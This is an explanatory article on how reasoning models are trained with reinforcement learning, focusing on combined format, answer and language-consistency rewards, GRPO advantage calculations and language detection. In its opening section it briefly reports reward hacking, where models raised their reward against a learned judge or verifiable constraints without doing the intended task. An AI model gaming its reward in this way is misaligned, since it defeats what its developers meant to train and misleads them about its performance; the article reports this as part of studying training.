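# All-or-nothing rewards for format, correct answer and language in training reasoning models

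## What are reasoning models rewarded for, and how does the reward change them?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, gives OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ models as examples. The working is called the reasoning trace and usually appears between "think" tags. It can run to thousands of words, with false starts, checks and corrections. The answer that follows is often just a number or a piece of code.

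Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A complete attempt, including both the trace and the answer, is called a rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model this way for 10,400 steps, without first training it on worked examples. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Apart from a short prompt template, the developers specified what they wanted only through the scoring rule, so its details matter a great deal.

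### Programs in place of learned judges

In the older practice of training on human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between responses, then score responses with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict those preferences. Mathematics and code can be scored more simply, by a program that compares the final answer with a stored one or runs the code against tests. A reward that a fixed program computes in this way is called a verifiable reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists three kinds: matching a reference answer, executing code, and checking constraints such as the layout of the output.

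DeepSeek said it avoided learned judges on reasoning tasks partly because of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In the first version of its report, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that it had found that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. It also objected that retraining such judges takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

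A later revision of the report gives an example of the hacking. While DeepSeek trained a model against a learned judge of helpfulness, the reward went up but performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, went down. This is good evidence that a learned judge's scores can diverge from what its makers want, but only indirect evidence about mathematics, because this judge scored helpfulness. DeepSeek still used learned judges for general requests, where no program can determine what a good response is, but it used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of DeepSeek-R1's final training stage.

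Grading with a fixed program limits what a developer can train on. The answers to DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions are all numbers, expressions or equations, and the company left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Models can also hack these rewards. Mroueh considers verifiable rewards more resilient than learned ones, but cites work by Lambert and colleagues (2024) in which models hacked verifiable constraints when training did little to keep them close to their starting point.

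### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it usually turns these scores into changes in the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second network called a critic to predict, from a partly written response, how much reward the finished response will earn. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself, and prediction is especially hard with long reasoning traces, where the model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. GRPO drops the critic and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same question.

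A step goes like this:

1. The model writes G rollouts for one question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 for each of 32 questions, 512 in all.
2. The scoring program gives each rollout a reward, r.
3. The training code computes the group's mean reward, μ, and subtracts it from each rollout's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean. This gives the rollout's advantage: A = (r − μ) / σ.
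5. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, with more force the larger the advantage.

The last step uses the ratio of a rollout's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it. Training tries to maximise this ratio times the advantage. A limit, ε, keeps a single rollout from changing the model too much. Once the ratio for a good rollout rises above 1 + ε, or the ratio for a bad one falls below 1 − ε, moving it further in that direction earns no additional benefit. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral reports an upper limit between 0.26 and 0.28 for its first reasoning model, while DeepSeek used 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. Many versions also penalise the model for diverging from a reference copy. Mistral removed this penalty on the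 grounds that the model diverges substantially anyway and the copy uses computing power.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training makes the model's responses more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest. GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage, so it reinforces a wrong turn in a successful solution as much as the step that solved the problem. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a review of a related training method, counts this among GRPO's main limitations because a single score for a whole response makes it very hard to tell which tokens contributed to it.

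### What a 0/1 reward does to a group

Suppose the reward can only be 1 (a pass) or 0 (a fail), and let p be the share of the group that passes. The mean reward is then p. The variance is the mean of the squared rewards minus the square of the mean. Squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p), and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Putting these into the formula for the advantage gives:

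- for a pass: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = +√((1 − p)/p)
- for a fail: (0 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

Mroueh derives both expressions for a model's true pass rate on a question. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives them for a finite group, the case that arises in practice.

If one of eight rollouts passes, p is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The pass gets (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or +2.65, and each of the seven fails gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33, or −0.38. Before rounding, the seven fails add up to −2.65, so the push towards the one success equals the combined push away from the failures. Li, Lan and Qi show that this balance holds at every pass rate between 0 and 1. Averaged over the group, the push on each side is √(p(1 − p)), shown in the last column below.

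| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Push on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

Training therefore strongly reinforces the rare success on a hard question and barely penalises the many failures, while on an easy question it mostly punishes the rare failure. Mroueh also proves that repeated rounds of an idealised GRPO, with the penalty for straying kept, bring the pass rate to a level above the model's starting rate, assuming that rate is greater than zero.

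If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the raw formula would divide zero by zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator, as Mroueh does in one version of the formula, makes the advantage 0. The model therefore learns nothing from a question it always gets right or never gets right. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) reaches the same result from the strength of the training signal, which is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The signal is strongest when half the rollouts pass and is zero when none or all do. Mistral found that such groups also made its updates smaller and noisier, and it filters them out before forming a training batch.

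Magistral's training also differs in how it scales rewards. It subtracts the group mean, but it then rescales across a larger batch instead of dividing by the group's own standard deviation. Before rescaling, the pass in the example gets +0.875 and each fail gets −0.125. The pass's value is still seven times the size of each fail's, and a group whose answers all get the same reward still adds no training signal.

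### Where the three requirements came from

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for format, and added them with equal weight. To earn the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between think tags, which made the reasoning easy to find and study. The company says it deliberately limited its constraints to this structure so that it could watch how the model's reasoning developed without steering its content.

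The resulting reasoning was effective but hard to read, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. DeepSeek suggests this happened because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. That explains why the model could mix them, but not why training on mathematics would make mixing more common. The way GRPO scores rollouts helps explain the increase. In a group of eight rollouts, four might mix languages and four might use only one. If three of the mixed rollouts pass and one of the others does, half the group passes, so each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1. The mixed rollouts then average +0.5 and the others −0.5, so training favours mixing even though none of the checks involve language.

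In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used English mathematics problems to test saved copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from successive points in its GRPO training. At the start, 25% of responses mixed languages. These scored 0.118 above their group's average, while single-language responses scored 0.039 below. The share of mixed responses rose to 73% by step 800 and 100% by step 1,800. Single-language responses did slightly better at step 1,200, although the paper's summary describes mixed responses as consistently ahead. All the shares are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small sample. Still, larger models show a similar pattern. On 500 Chinese-language problems, the researchers found language switches in 8.8% of responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional chat model, and 77.4% from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model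 from the same family.

For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a third reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that belong to the target language, normally the language of the question. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency fell steadily during training without this reward and stayed stable with it, though the reward slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek accepted the reduction because people prefer output they can read.

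When Li, Xin and colleagues ran both models on the Chinese problems, DeepSeek-R1 switched languages in 27.1% of its responses and R1-Zero in only 10.9%, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. They suspect the cause is their test method, which always took the most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled more freely. But R1-Zero produced more foreign text overall, at 0.82% of tokens compared with 0.38% for R1. A reward for the share of target-language words could well produce this pattern, since a stray foreign word barely lowers the reward.

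Mistral had the same problem a few months later. In early experiments without language constraints, its models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. The text was coherent, but Mistral judged it undesirable for users, and *Magistral* (June 2025) describes a small bonus for responses that stay in the language of the problem.

Most early replications of DeepSeek-R1 do not seem to have adopted its language reward. Zhang and colleagues tabulate the rewards used in 15 replications. Eight rewarded accuracy and format, five accuracy alone, and two accuracy and length. The table lists no language rewards, but it may be incomplete, since it lists only accuracy and format for DeepSeek-R1 itself.

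Leaving language out of the reward matters most for people who ask questions in languages other than English. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANG*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multilingual mathematics with rewards for accuracy and format only. The model gave a correct answer entirely in the language of the question for 30.9% of the English problems and for no more than 0.7% in any of nine other languages. A response could fail this test because of a wrong answer or the wrong language, but Fan and colleagues describe models as often drifting towards English when nothing constrains the language. Language mixing persists in newer work. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, built a collection of 14,000 reasoning traces from 17 models in 23 languages to study it.

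Fan and colleagues' method gives a response a reward of 1 if it follows the required format, reaches the correct answer and stays in the language of the question, and 0 otherwise.

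## How does each of the three checks decide pass or fail?

Fan and colleagues treat a response, o, as a reasoning trace followed by a final answer, and define its reward as follows:

R(o) = 1 if R_format(o) = 1 and R_acc(o) = 1 and R_lc(o) = 1; otherwise R(o) = 0.

Each term inside the condition is the result of a separate check and can only be 1 or 0:

- R_format, the format check, is 1 if the response has its reasoning between think tags and gives its final answer inside \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a box around a formula.
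- R_acc, the answer check, is 1 if the answer extracted from the response matches the stored answer under a fixed set of rules.
- R_lc, the language check, is 1 if both the trace and the final answer are in the language of the question.

The reward is the product of the three results, so a single 0 makes it 0. The order of the checks does not affect the reward, so a program can start with the check that needs the least computation and stop at the first failure.

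Whoever codes the checks must decide how to handle cases the definition doesn't cover, such as a response with several boxes, two expressions that look different but are equal, or a mostly Korean trace with some English. Published versions handle these cases differently.

### Format

A format check searches for a pattern of characters. *Magistral* has particularly explicit rules. A response to a mathematics question passes if it meets all of these conditions:

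- It starts with an opening think tag and contains the matching closing tag.
- It contains exactly one such pair of tags.
- The part after the closing tag includes the final answer in a box.

For programming questions, the answer section must instead contain at least one code block labelled with a programming language. Mistral states the format in the system prompt, the instructions that come before every question, and also tells the model there to write its thoughts and summary in the language of the task. The model therefore does not have to discover the rules by trial and error.

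The tags also let a program separate the trace from the answer, which the other checks may need to do. Requiring exactly one pair makes sense because a second closing tag would make it unclear where the answer begins. Fan and colleagues say the tags and the box must be present but do not state a limit on their number. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a model called M-Thinker. They use a regular expression, a formal description of a text pattern, to test whether each response consists of a tagged trace followed by an answer.

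Some developers test for other visible defects at the same point. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give no reward to a response that lacks the tags or repeats itself. One of their rules rejects any response in which a line of at least 20 characters appears 20 times or more.

None of these rules concern the quality of the reasoning, and a one-word trace would satisfy Mistral's. But Fan and colleagues limit training sequences to 16,384 tokens, so a response that reaches the limit before giving its boxed answer fails the format check, however good its reasoning.

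### Answer

The answer check ignores the reasoning and looks only at the result. A typical program works like this:

1. It finds the last \boxed{} and copies the contents. A model may box an intermediate result or correct an earlier answer, so the last box is the most likely to hold the final one. Formulas contain braces of their own, as in \boxed{\frac{1}{201}}, so the program counts opening and closing braces to find where the box ends.
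2. It normalises the extracted answer and the stored one, for example by removing spaces and converting different ways of writing a fraction into a single form.
3. It compares the two as text and passes the response if they are identical.
4. If they differ, it converts both into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal. A computer algebra program can do this by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. For example, (2x + 4) − (4 + 2x) gives 0, so the two expressions match.

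Mistral checks answers using several parsers, which turn text into expressions, and the algebra library SymPy. Fan and colleagues score their models on MMATH, a multilingual mathematics test, by extracting answers with a tool from the OpenCompass project and using Math-Verify to compare them with the correct answers.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SuperRL*, describe a more permissive version. Their program converts fractions to decimals, standardises units and variable names, and accepts a match with any of a question's acceptable answers.

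If a response has no box, their program falls back on the last number in the text as the answer. This gives the correct answer for a response that ends "so there are 9 divisors", but it gives 3 for one that ends "there are 9 divisors, as shown in step 3". The fallback matters in *SuperRL* because the reward depends only on the answer. Under Fan and colleagues' reward, a response without a box has already failed the format check, so a fallback could not change the total.

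To make answers checkable, Mistral filtered its mathematics problems before training, keeping 501,000 of about 699,000. It removed those that were incomplete or unsuitable for automatic checking, including proofs and questions with several parts. It also rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself, because a model guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time.

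Mistral's program checks code by running tests instead of matching a stored answer. It takes the first code block in the answer section and runs it against 20 randomly chosen tests, allowing four seconds and 300 megabytes of memory for each. The code has to pass all 20. The program uses the same tests for every response to a question. GRPO compares those responses with one another, so if the tests differed, a response could score higher only because its tests were easier.

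### What a language detector measures

Mathematical writing is hard for a language detector to classify because much of it belongs to no particular language. In *PolyMath* (2025), a collection of mathematics problems in 18 languages, natural language makes up about 97% of the easiest problems but only 44% to 56% at the three harder levels. Much of the notation, such as variable names, "sin" and LaTeX commands like \frac, uses Latin letters. A detector could mistake these for English or another European language.

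Mistral removes LaTeX and code blocks before running its language detector, and Wang and colleagues remove mathematical content with regular expressions. This also removes any ordinary words inside a formula or code comment, so the detector doesn't check them. Fan and colleagues use langdetect as their detector, but their definition of the language check doesn't include a removal step.

Both langdetect and fastText, the detector Mistral uses, classify text by its character n-grams, short runs of neighbouring characters. The word "the" contains the two-character runs "th" and "he" and the three-character run "the". These runs are common in English and much rarer in Finnish. Given enough runs, a detector can identify a language without a dictionary or grammatical analysis.

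The open-source library langdetect has a stored profile for each of 55 languages, recording how often n-grams of one to three characters occur in it. The program works in these steps:

1. It removes web and email addresses and keeps at most the first 10,000 characters of the text. If characters from other scripts outnumber basic Latin letters by more than two to one, it deletes the Latin letters.
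2. It gives all 55 languages the same starting probability.
3. It picks an n-gram from the text at random and multiplies each language's probability by that n-gram's frequency in the language, plus a small constant. The constant prevents one unfamiliar n-gram from ruling a language out.
4. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and continues drawing n-grams until one language exceeds 0.99999 or it has made about 1,000 draws.
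5. It runs this procedure seven times, averages the results and lists every language with a probability above 0.1.

Unless the developer fixes the random seed, langdetect's random draws can give different results for the same text, especially a short or mixed one, so the reward is not fully repeatable. Malay is one of the 18 languages in *PolyMath*, but langdetect has no profile for it, so a check that uses langdetect could never recognise a Malay response as Malay. Fan and colleagues report PolyMath results for the other 17 languages. Langdetect labels simplified and traditional Chinese separately, so a developer who wants to accept either has to merge the two labels.

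The other detector, fastText, is a small trained classifier. It has learned a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word and character n-gram. To classify a text, it averages the vectors of the text's words and n-grams and calculates a score for each language from the average. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The best-known published version covers 176 languages. fastText classifies without random sampling, so the same input gives the same result.

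### Why 0.99 does not mean 99%

A language detector's probability measures how strongly the evidence favours one label over the others, assuming the text is in only one language. It is not the share of the text in that language.

Suppose that three-quarters of a text's n-grams are typical of language A and a quarter are typical of language B, and that each is ten times as common in its own language as in the other. Of 20 n-grams from this text, about 15 are typical of A and 5 of B. Multiplying their ratios gives odds of 10¹⁵ to 10⁵, or ten billion to one, in favour of A. The probability of A is therefore 0.9999999999, although A accounts for only 75% of the text. langdetect would stop earlier, once the probability had passed 0.99999.

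Averaging does not prevent this in fastText. Suppose Korean scores 20 points above English on a purely Korean text and 20 points below it on a purely English one. If 70% of a text's features are Korean and 30% are English, Korean leads by 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 points. If these are the only two languages considered, the softmax gives Korean a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or about 0.9997.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with M-Thinker's method and gave it a probability problem in Thai. Its response switched repeatedly between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a line. When they ran langdetect on the response, it returned Thai with a probability of 0.9999995.

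Deleting Latin letters can have an even larger effect. When a response mixes only Korean and English, and English makes up less than a third of the characters counted, langdetect deletes the English before classifying the response. A high probability for Korean then does not show how much English the response contained.

### Labels, shares and cut-offs

The result of a language check also depends on whether the whole response gets one label or each part gets its own. Some developers use a single label for the whole response, which can miss a short answer in a different language from a long trace. Fan and colleagues require both the trace and the answer to match the question. Mistral runs fastText separately on the question, the trace and the answer and requires all three labels to agree. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which tests eight models on PolyMath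 problems, reports separate consistency scores for traces and answers. Separate labels work less well when the answer is only a few words long, because the detector has very few n-grams to use.

M-Thinker's rule looks stricter, but it can still pass text that mixes languages. Zhang and colleagues use langdetect to obtain the set of languages in a text, written φ(x). The trace and the answer must both pass, and each passes only if its set contains the language of the question and no other. But langdetect lists only languages with an average probability above 0.1, and it listed only Thai for the mixed Thai response. The rule therefore rejects text when the detector is undecided between languages, rather than whenever the text contains more than one.

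Wang and colleagues avoid a single verdict by dividing the trace into steps. In their formula for step-level language consistency (SLC), T is the trace and L is the target language:

SLC(T, L) = (number of steps in L) / (number of steps in any natural language)

The SLC calculation treats each line as a step, removes the mathematics and runs langdetect on what remains. Lines containing only mathematics are excluded. If the target language is French and a trace has nine lines in French, one in English and two containing only formulas, its SLC is 9/10, or 0.9. Each remaining line has equal weight, regardless of length.

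The language check needs a cut-off to turn the share of text in the target language into a pass or a fail. Wang and colleagues raise the cut-off from 10% to 95% during training. For their main test results, they require at least 90%, which allows for detector errors and a few stray words.

The cut-off can change which method appears to work best. On MMATH, they measured the percentage of responses that were both correct and above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 80%, M-Thinker scored 38.2% and their own method scored 37.9%. At 95%, their method fell only to 34.3%, while M-Thinker fell to 22.9%, below the 27.2% scored by a simpler method that rewards a single label for the whole response.

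An average can also be misleading, because many responses can miss the 90% cut-off even when the average is above it. When Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with that simpler method, an average of 90.4% of the steps in its French traces were in French. But 29.3% of its responses were correct and only 14.6% were correct and also reached the cut-off, so about half of the correct responses fell short.

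DeepSeek-R1's language reward is the share of words in the target language, with no cut-off. Counting words requires a rule for separating them, which is harder to write for Chinese and Thai because they don't normally put spaces between words.

Counting letters is a simpler way to check the language because it needs no language detector. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) study models that reason in Greek. They remove code and LaTeX from each trace, divide the number of Greek letters by the total number of Greek and Latin letters, and report how many traces reach 0.9. This works only because Greek has its own alphabet, so the same calculation could not distinguish French from English. They also note that a ratio for the whole trace can miss a short passage in another language, so they labelled individual sentences by hand in about 150 traces for each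 condition they tested.

| Source | What it measures | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Language of the trace and the answer, from langdetect | Both match the question |
| *Magistral* | One fastText label each for the question, trace and answer | All three agree |
| *Think Natively* | Set of languages that langdetect finds in the trace and in the answer | Only the question's language in each |
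| Wang and colleagues | Share of lines in the target language | Rises from 10% to 95% in training; 90% in the main tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Share of words in the target language | None; the share is the reward |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek share of Greek and Latin letters | 90%, used for testing |

### One question, five responses

Fan and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and language with a question in Korean about how many positive divisors 196 has. The answer is 3 × 3 = 9, because 196 = 2² × 7² and a divisor can contain zero, one or two factors of each prime.

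Responses B and C below follow their two examples. A, D and E are invented for comparison. All five have the required think tags.

| Response | Format | Answer | Language | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Korean throughout, with 9 in a box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Korean throughout, with 6 in a box | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C. English throughout, with 9 in a box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D. Korean throughout, ending with 9 but no box | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
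| E. Mostly Korean, with two English lines and 9 in a box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For A, the program finds the tags and the box, extracts 9, matches it to the stored answer and gets the label "Korean" for both the trace and the answer. B mistakenly multiplies 3 by 2, so the program extracts 6 and the answer check fails. C reaches 9, but langdetect labels its text English, which does not match the Korean question.

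D also reaches the right number, but without a box the program has nothing to extract, so both the answer check and the format check fail. The last-number fallback would find the 9 and change the answer result to 1, but the reward would still be 0 because the format check fails.

Whether E passes depends on how the program measures language. Suppose E's trace has eight Korean lines of 30 characters each, two English lines of 40 letters each and three lines of pure mathematics. The program removes the mathematics, which leaves 240 Korean characters and 80 Latin letters. Because the Korean characters outnumber the Latin letters by three to one, langdetect deletes the English and labels the trace Korean. The short answer is entirely in Korean, so E passes.

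E scores 8/10, or 0.8, under Wang and colleagues' formula, so it would fail a 90% cut-off. Korean characters make up 240 of its 320 letters, or 0.75. That share understates the amount of Korean, because each Korean character represents a whole syllable, which would usually take several letters in English.

If these five responses formed a GRPO group, only A and E would pass under Fan and colleagues' reward. They would each have an advantage of +1.22, and the other three would each have −0.82. B and C would get the same penalty, although C solved the problem and B stayed in Korean. If the language check instead required 90% of the lines to be Korean, only A would pass. Its advantage would rise to +2.00 and E's would fall to −0.50, so training would make E less likely instead of more likely.

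## Why demand all three at once instead of adding up points?

In the five-response example, the correct English solution and the incorrect Korean one got the same penalty. Most published rewards would have scored them differently. These rewards give partial credit for passing some of the checks, but they vary widely in how much each check is worth.

### How published recipes combine the checks

The simplest way to combine the rewards is to add them. *DeepSeek-R1* does this with its accuracy, format and language rewards, so a response can get two of the three without solving the problem. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical reasoning method called CURE-Med, which adds 0.65 for a correct answer, 0.30 for the right language and 0.05 for format. CURE-Med checks the language of only the final answer.

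*ReasonXL* (2026), which covers reasoning in German, French, Italian and Spanish, uses a weighted sum in which language counts for 0.2. The trace contributes 60% of the language score and the rest of the response 40%. The format reward is also a sum: 0.1 for an opening think tag, 0.3 for a properly closed pair, 0.1 for a boxed answer and 0.5 if the reasoning ends before the box appears.

Other developers require a response to pass one of the checks before it can earn any reward. In *Magistral*, a response that breaks the format rules gets 0 and is graded no further. A response that follows them gets 0.1, plus 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for passing the language check. A response that passes all three checks therefore gets 1.1, minus up to 0.1 if it is very long.

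Lundin and colleagues also require the correct format before giving any reward in Fikiria, their training recipe for mathematics in Swahili. A correctly formatted response earns 0.50 for a correct answer and up to 0.25 for its Swahili reasoning. They score the reasoning with ChrF++, which measures how many short runs of characters it shares with a worked solution in Swahili. They wanted the language reward to be independent of correctness, so a correctly formatted response with a wrong answer can still earn credit for its Swahili.

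In *GRPO Beyond English*, a study from Apple, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) reward a response only if its answer is correct. If a correct answer is worth 1, the response can earn another 0.5 for format and 0.5 for reasoning in the desired language. By contrast, in *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) require a response to pass checks for format, language and repetition to earn anything. A response that passes gets 1 if its answer is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong.

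Scores can also be negative. In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for financial questions with −2 for bad format, −1.5 for a well-formatted wrong answer and +2 for a correct one. They subtracted another 0.5 if neither Chinese nor English made up at least 80% of the response. This penalty discourages mixing languages, but it doesn't apply when the model answers a Chinese question entirely in English.

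For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a language consistency reward. It gives no weights for them, so a reader can't tell whether a correct answer in the wrong language would score higher than a wrong answer in the right language.

In *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, the reward programs read only the text after the closing think tag. A mathematics response gets 0 if it runs out of tokens or lacks a single final-answer statement with a prescribed Arabic marker. Otherwise it gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from negligible adjustments. Reasoning in English doesn't lower the reward, provided the answer section has the Arabic marker.

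In Jais 3, the reward for instruction-following tasks is the share of the user's constraints that the answer satisfies, minus up to 0.2 for text in the wrong script. With this penalty alone, an English answer that met every constraint of an Arabic request would still get 0.8, so the developers also cap the reward at 0 when an answer makes substantial use of the wrong script.

| Recipe | Format | Answer | Language |
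|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Added | Added, same weight as format | Adds the share of target-language words |
| CURE-Med, in Lundin and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30, final answer only |
| *ReasonXL* | Weighted, in four instalments | Weighted, right or wrong | Weight of 0.2 |
| *Magistral* | Gate, then 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fikiria, in Lundin and colleagues | Gate | 0.50 | Up to 0.25 |
| Dobler and colleagues | 0.5, only if the answer is correct | 1 | 0.5, only if the answer is correct |
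| Pang and colleagues | −2 for a failure | +2 or −1.5 | −0.5 for mixing |
| *Jais 3*, mathematics | Gate, with an Arabic marker | 1 | No check on the trace |
| Liu and colleagues | Gate | 1 if correct, 0.1 if wrong | Gate |
| Fan and colleagues | Gate | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | Gate |

### The same eight responses under seven rewards

Suppose a model writes eight well-formatted responses to a Korean question. One is correct and in Korean, three are correct but in English, and four are in Korean but wrong. With Magistral's weights, the rewards are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.2. The mean is (1.1 + 3 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.2)/8 = 0.6125 and the standard deviation is about 0.414, so each correct English response has an advantage of (1.0 − 0.6125)/0.414, or +0.94.

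The table gives the reward and then the advantage for each kind of response, using the standard GRPO formula throughout. Each part of DeepSeek-R1's sum is assumed to run from 0 to 1. In Pang and colleagues' setup, the question and the target language would both be Chinese.

| Reward | Correct, in Korean (1) | Correct, in English (3) | Wrong, in Korean (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 1 → +2.65 | 0 → −0.38 | 0 → −0.38 |
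| *DeepSeek-R1* | 3 → +2.65 | 2 → −0.38 | 2 → −0.38 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 → +2.62 | 0 → −0.56 | 0.1 → −0.24 |
| CURE-Med | 1 → +1.89 | 0.70 → +0.59 | 0.35 → −0.92 |
| Dobler and colleagues | 2 → +1.44 | 1.5 → +0.83 | 0 → −0.98 |
| *Magistral* | 1.1 → +1.18 | 1.0 → +0.94 | 0.2 → −1.00 |
| Pang and colleagues | 2 → +1.00 | 2 → +1.00 | −1.5 → −1.00 |

With Magistral's weights, training would reinforce the English solutions almost as strongly as the Korean one, whereas with Liu and colleagues' reward it would discourage the English solutions more than it would discourage the wrong Korean answers.

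Some of these developers calculate advantages differently. Mistral's method gives advantages of +0.49, +0.39 and −0.41 before rescaling them across the batch, so the correct English responses still get much higher advantages than the wrong Korean ones. Pang and colleagues use a method related to PPO that relies on a critic, so their row shows only how the rewards compare.

In this group, DeepSeek-R1's sum produces the same advantages as the all-or-nothing reward. Every response that falls short fails one check, and since language and accuracy are worth the same, they all lose the same amount. English responses do well under the other rewards because those rewards give more points for a correct answer than for the right language, not because they add up the checks.

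The sum and the all-or-nothing reward give different results once a response fails two checks. If one of the wrong Korean answers is in English instead, the sum gives it 1 point. The response that passes all three checks then gets +2.00, the six that fail one check get 0, and the one that fails two gets −2.00. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all seven failing responses still get −0.38.

The weights matter even more when no response is a full pass. If a fifth wrong Korean answer replaces the full pass, the all-or-nothing reward gives all eight responses 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Magistral's weights, in the standard formula, give the English solutions +1.29 and the Korean answers −0.77, which would push the model firmly towards English. Liu and colleagues' reward gives the English solutions −1.29 and the Korean answers +0.77, which would push it firmly away from English.

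### How large does a language bonus have to be?

Adding up points creates a trade-off for a model that solves more problems in English than in the required language. Suppose the required language is Korean, all the model's responses are well formatted, and it is right with probability a in Korean and b in English. With Magistral's weights, a Korean response earns 0.2 + 0.9a on average and an English one earns 0.1 + 0.9b. Korean responses earn more only if b − a is less than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points.

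CURE-Med's weights raise that limit to 46 points. With DeepSeek-R1's weights, English could never score higher, because the language reward is as large as the accuracy reward. With Dobler and colleagues' bonus, the result depends on the ratio of the two accuracies. A correct Korean response gets a reward of 2 and a correct English one gets 1.5, so Korean scores higher on average if the model is more than three-quarters as accurate in Korean as in English. Under the all-or-nothing reward, any accuracy in Korean above zero is enough.

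Mistral found that its small bonus was enough. It translated 10% of its English problems into six languages, and the resulting model followed the user's language closely with little mixing. A strong multilingual model may lose so little by staying in the user's language that the 0.1 bonus makes up for it.

The same bonus can fail for a weaker model. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues trained three small models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for output in the target language. With these weights, switching to another language increases the reward only if it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. They then tested the models on MMATH in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The two Qwen3 models reasoned in the language of the question 99.9% of the time. The third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so reliably in every language except Korean. It answered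 38.9% of the Korean questions correctly, but 0.0% of its responses were both correct and in Korean.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same models with M-Thinker's method, which makes language a gate. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Language | Accuracy, 0.1 bonus | Joint score, 0.1 bonus | Joint score, M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 36.4% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
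| Portuguese | 38.1% | 38.0% | 33.9% |
| Japanese | 22.7% | 22.7% | 30.1% |
| Korean | 38.9% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| Thai | 23.7% | 23.6% | 25.7% |

Without Korean, the average joint score is 30.2% with the bonus and 31.3% with M-Thinker. On the two Qwen3 models, the two methods are within half a point. The gate seems to have made little difference where the bonus was already working and a very large difference where it wasn't. M-Thinker also rewards a trace for matching the model's English reasoning, as scored by another language model, so the gate may not be the only cause of the improvement.

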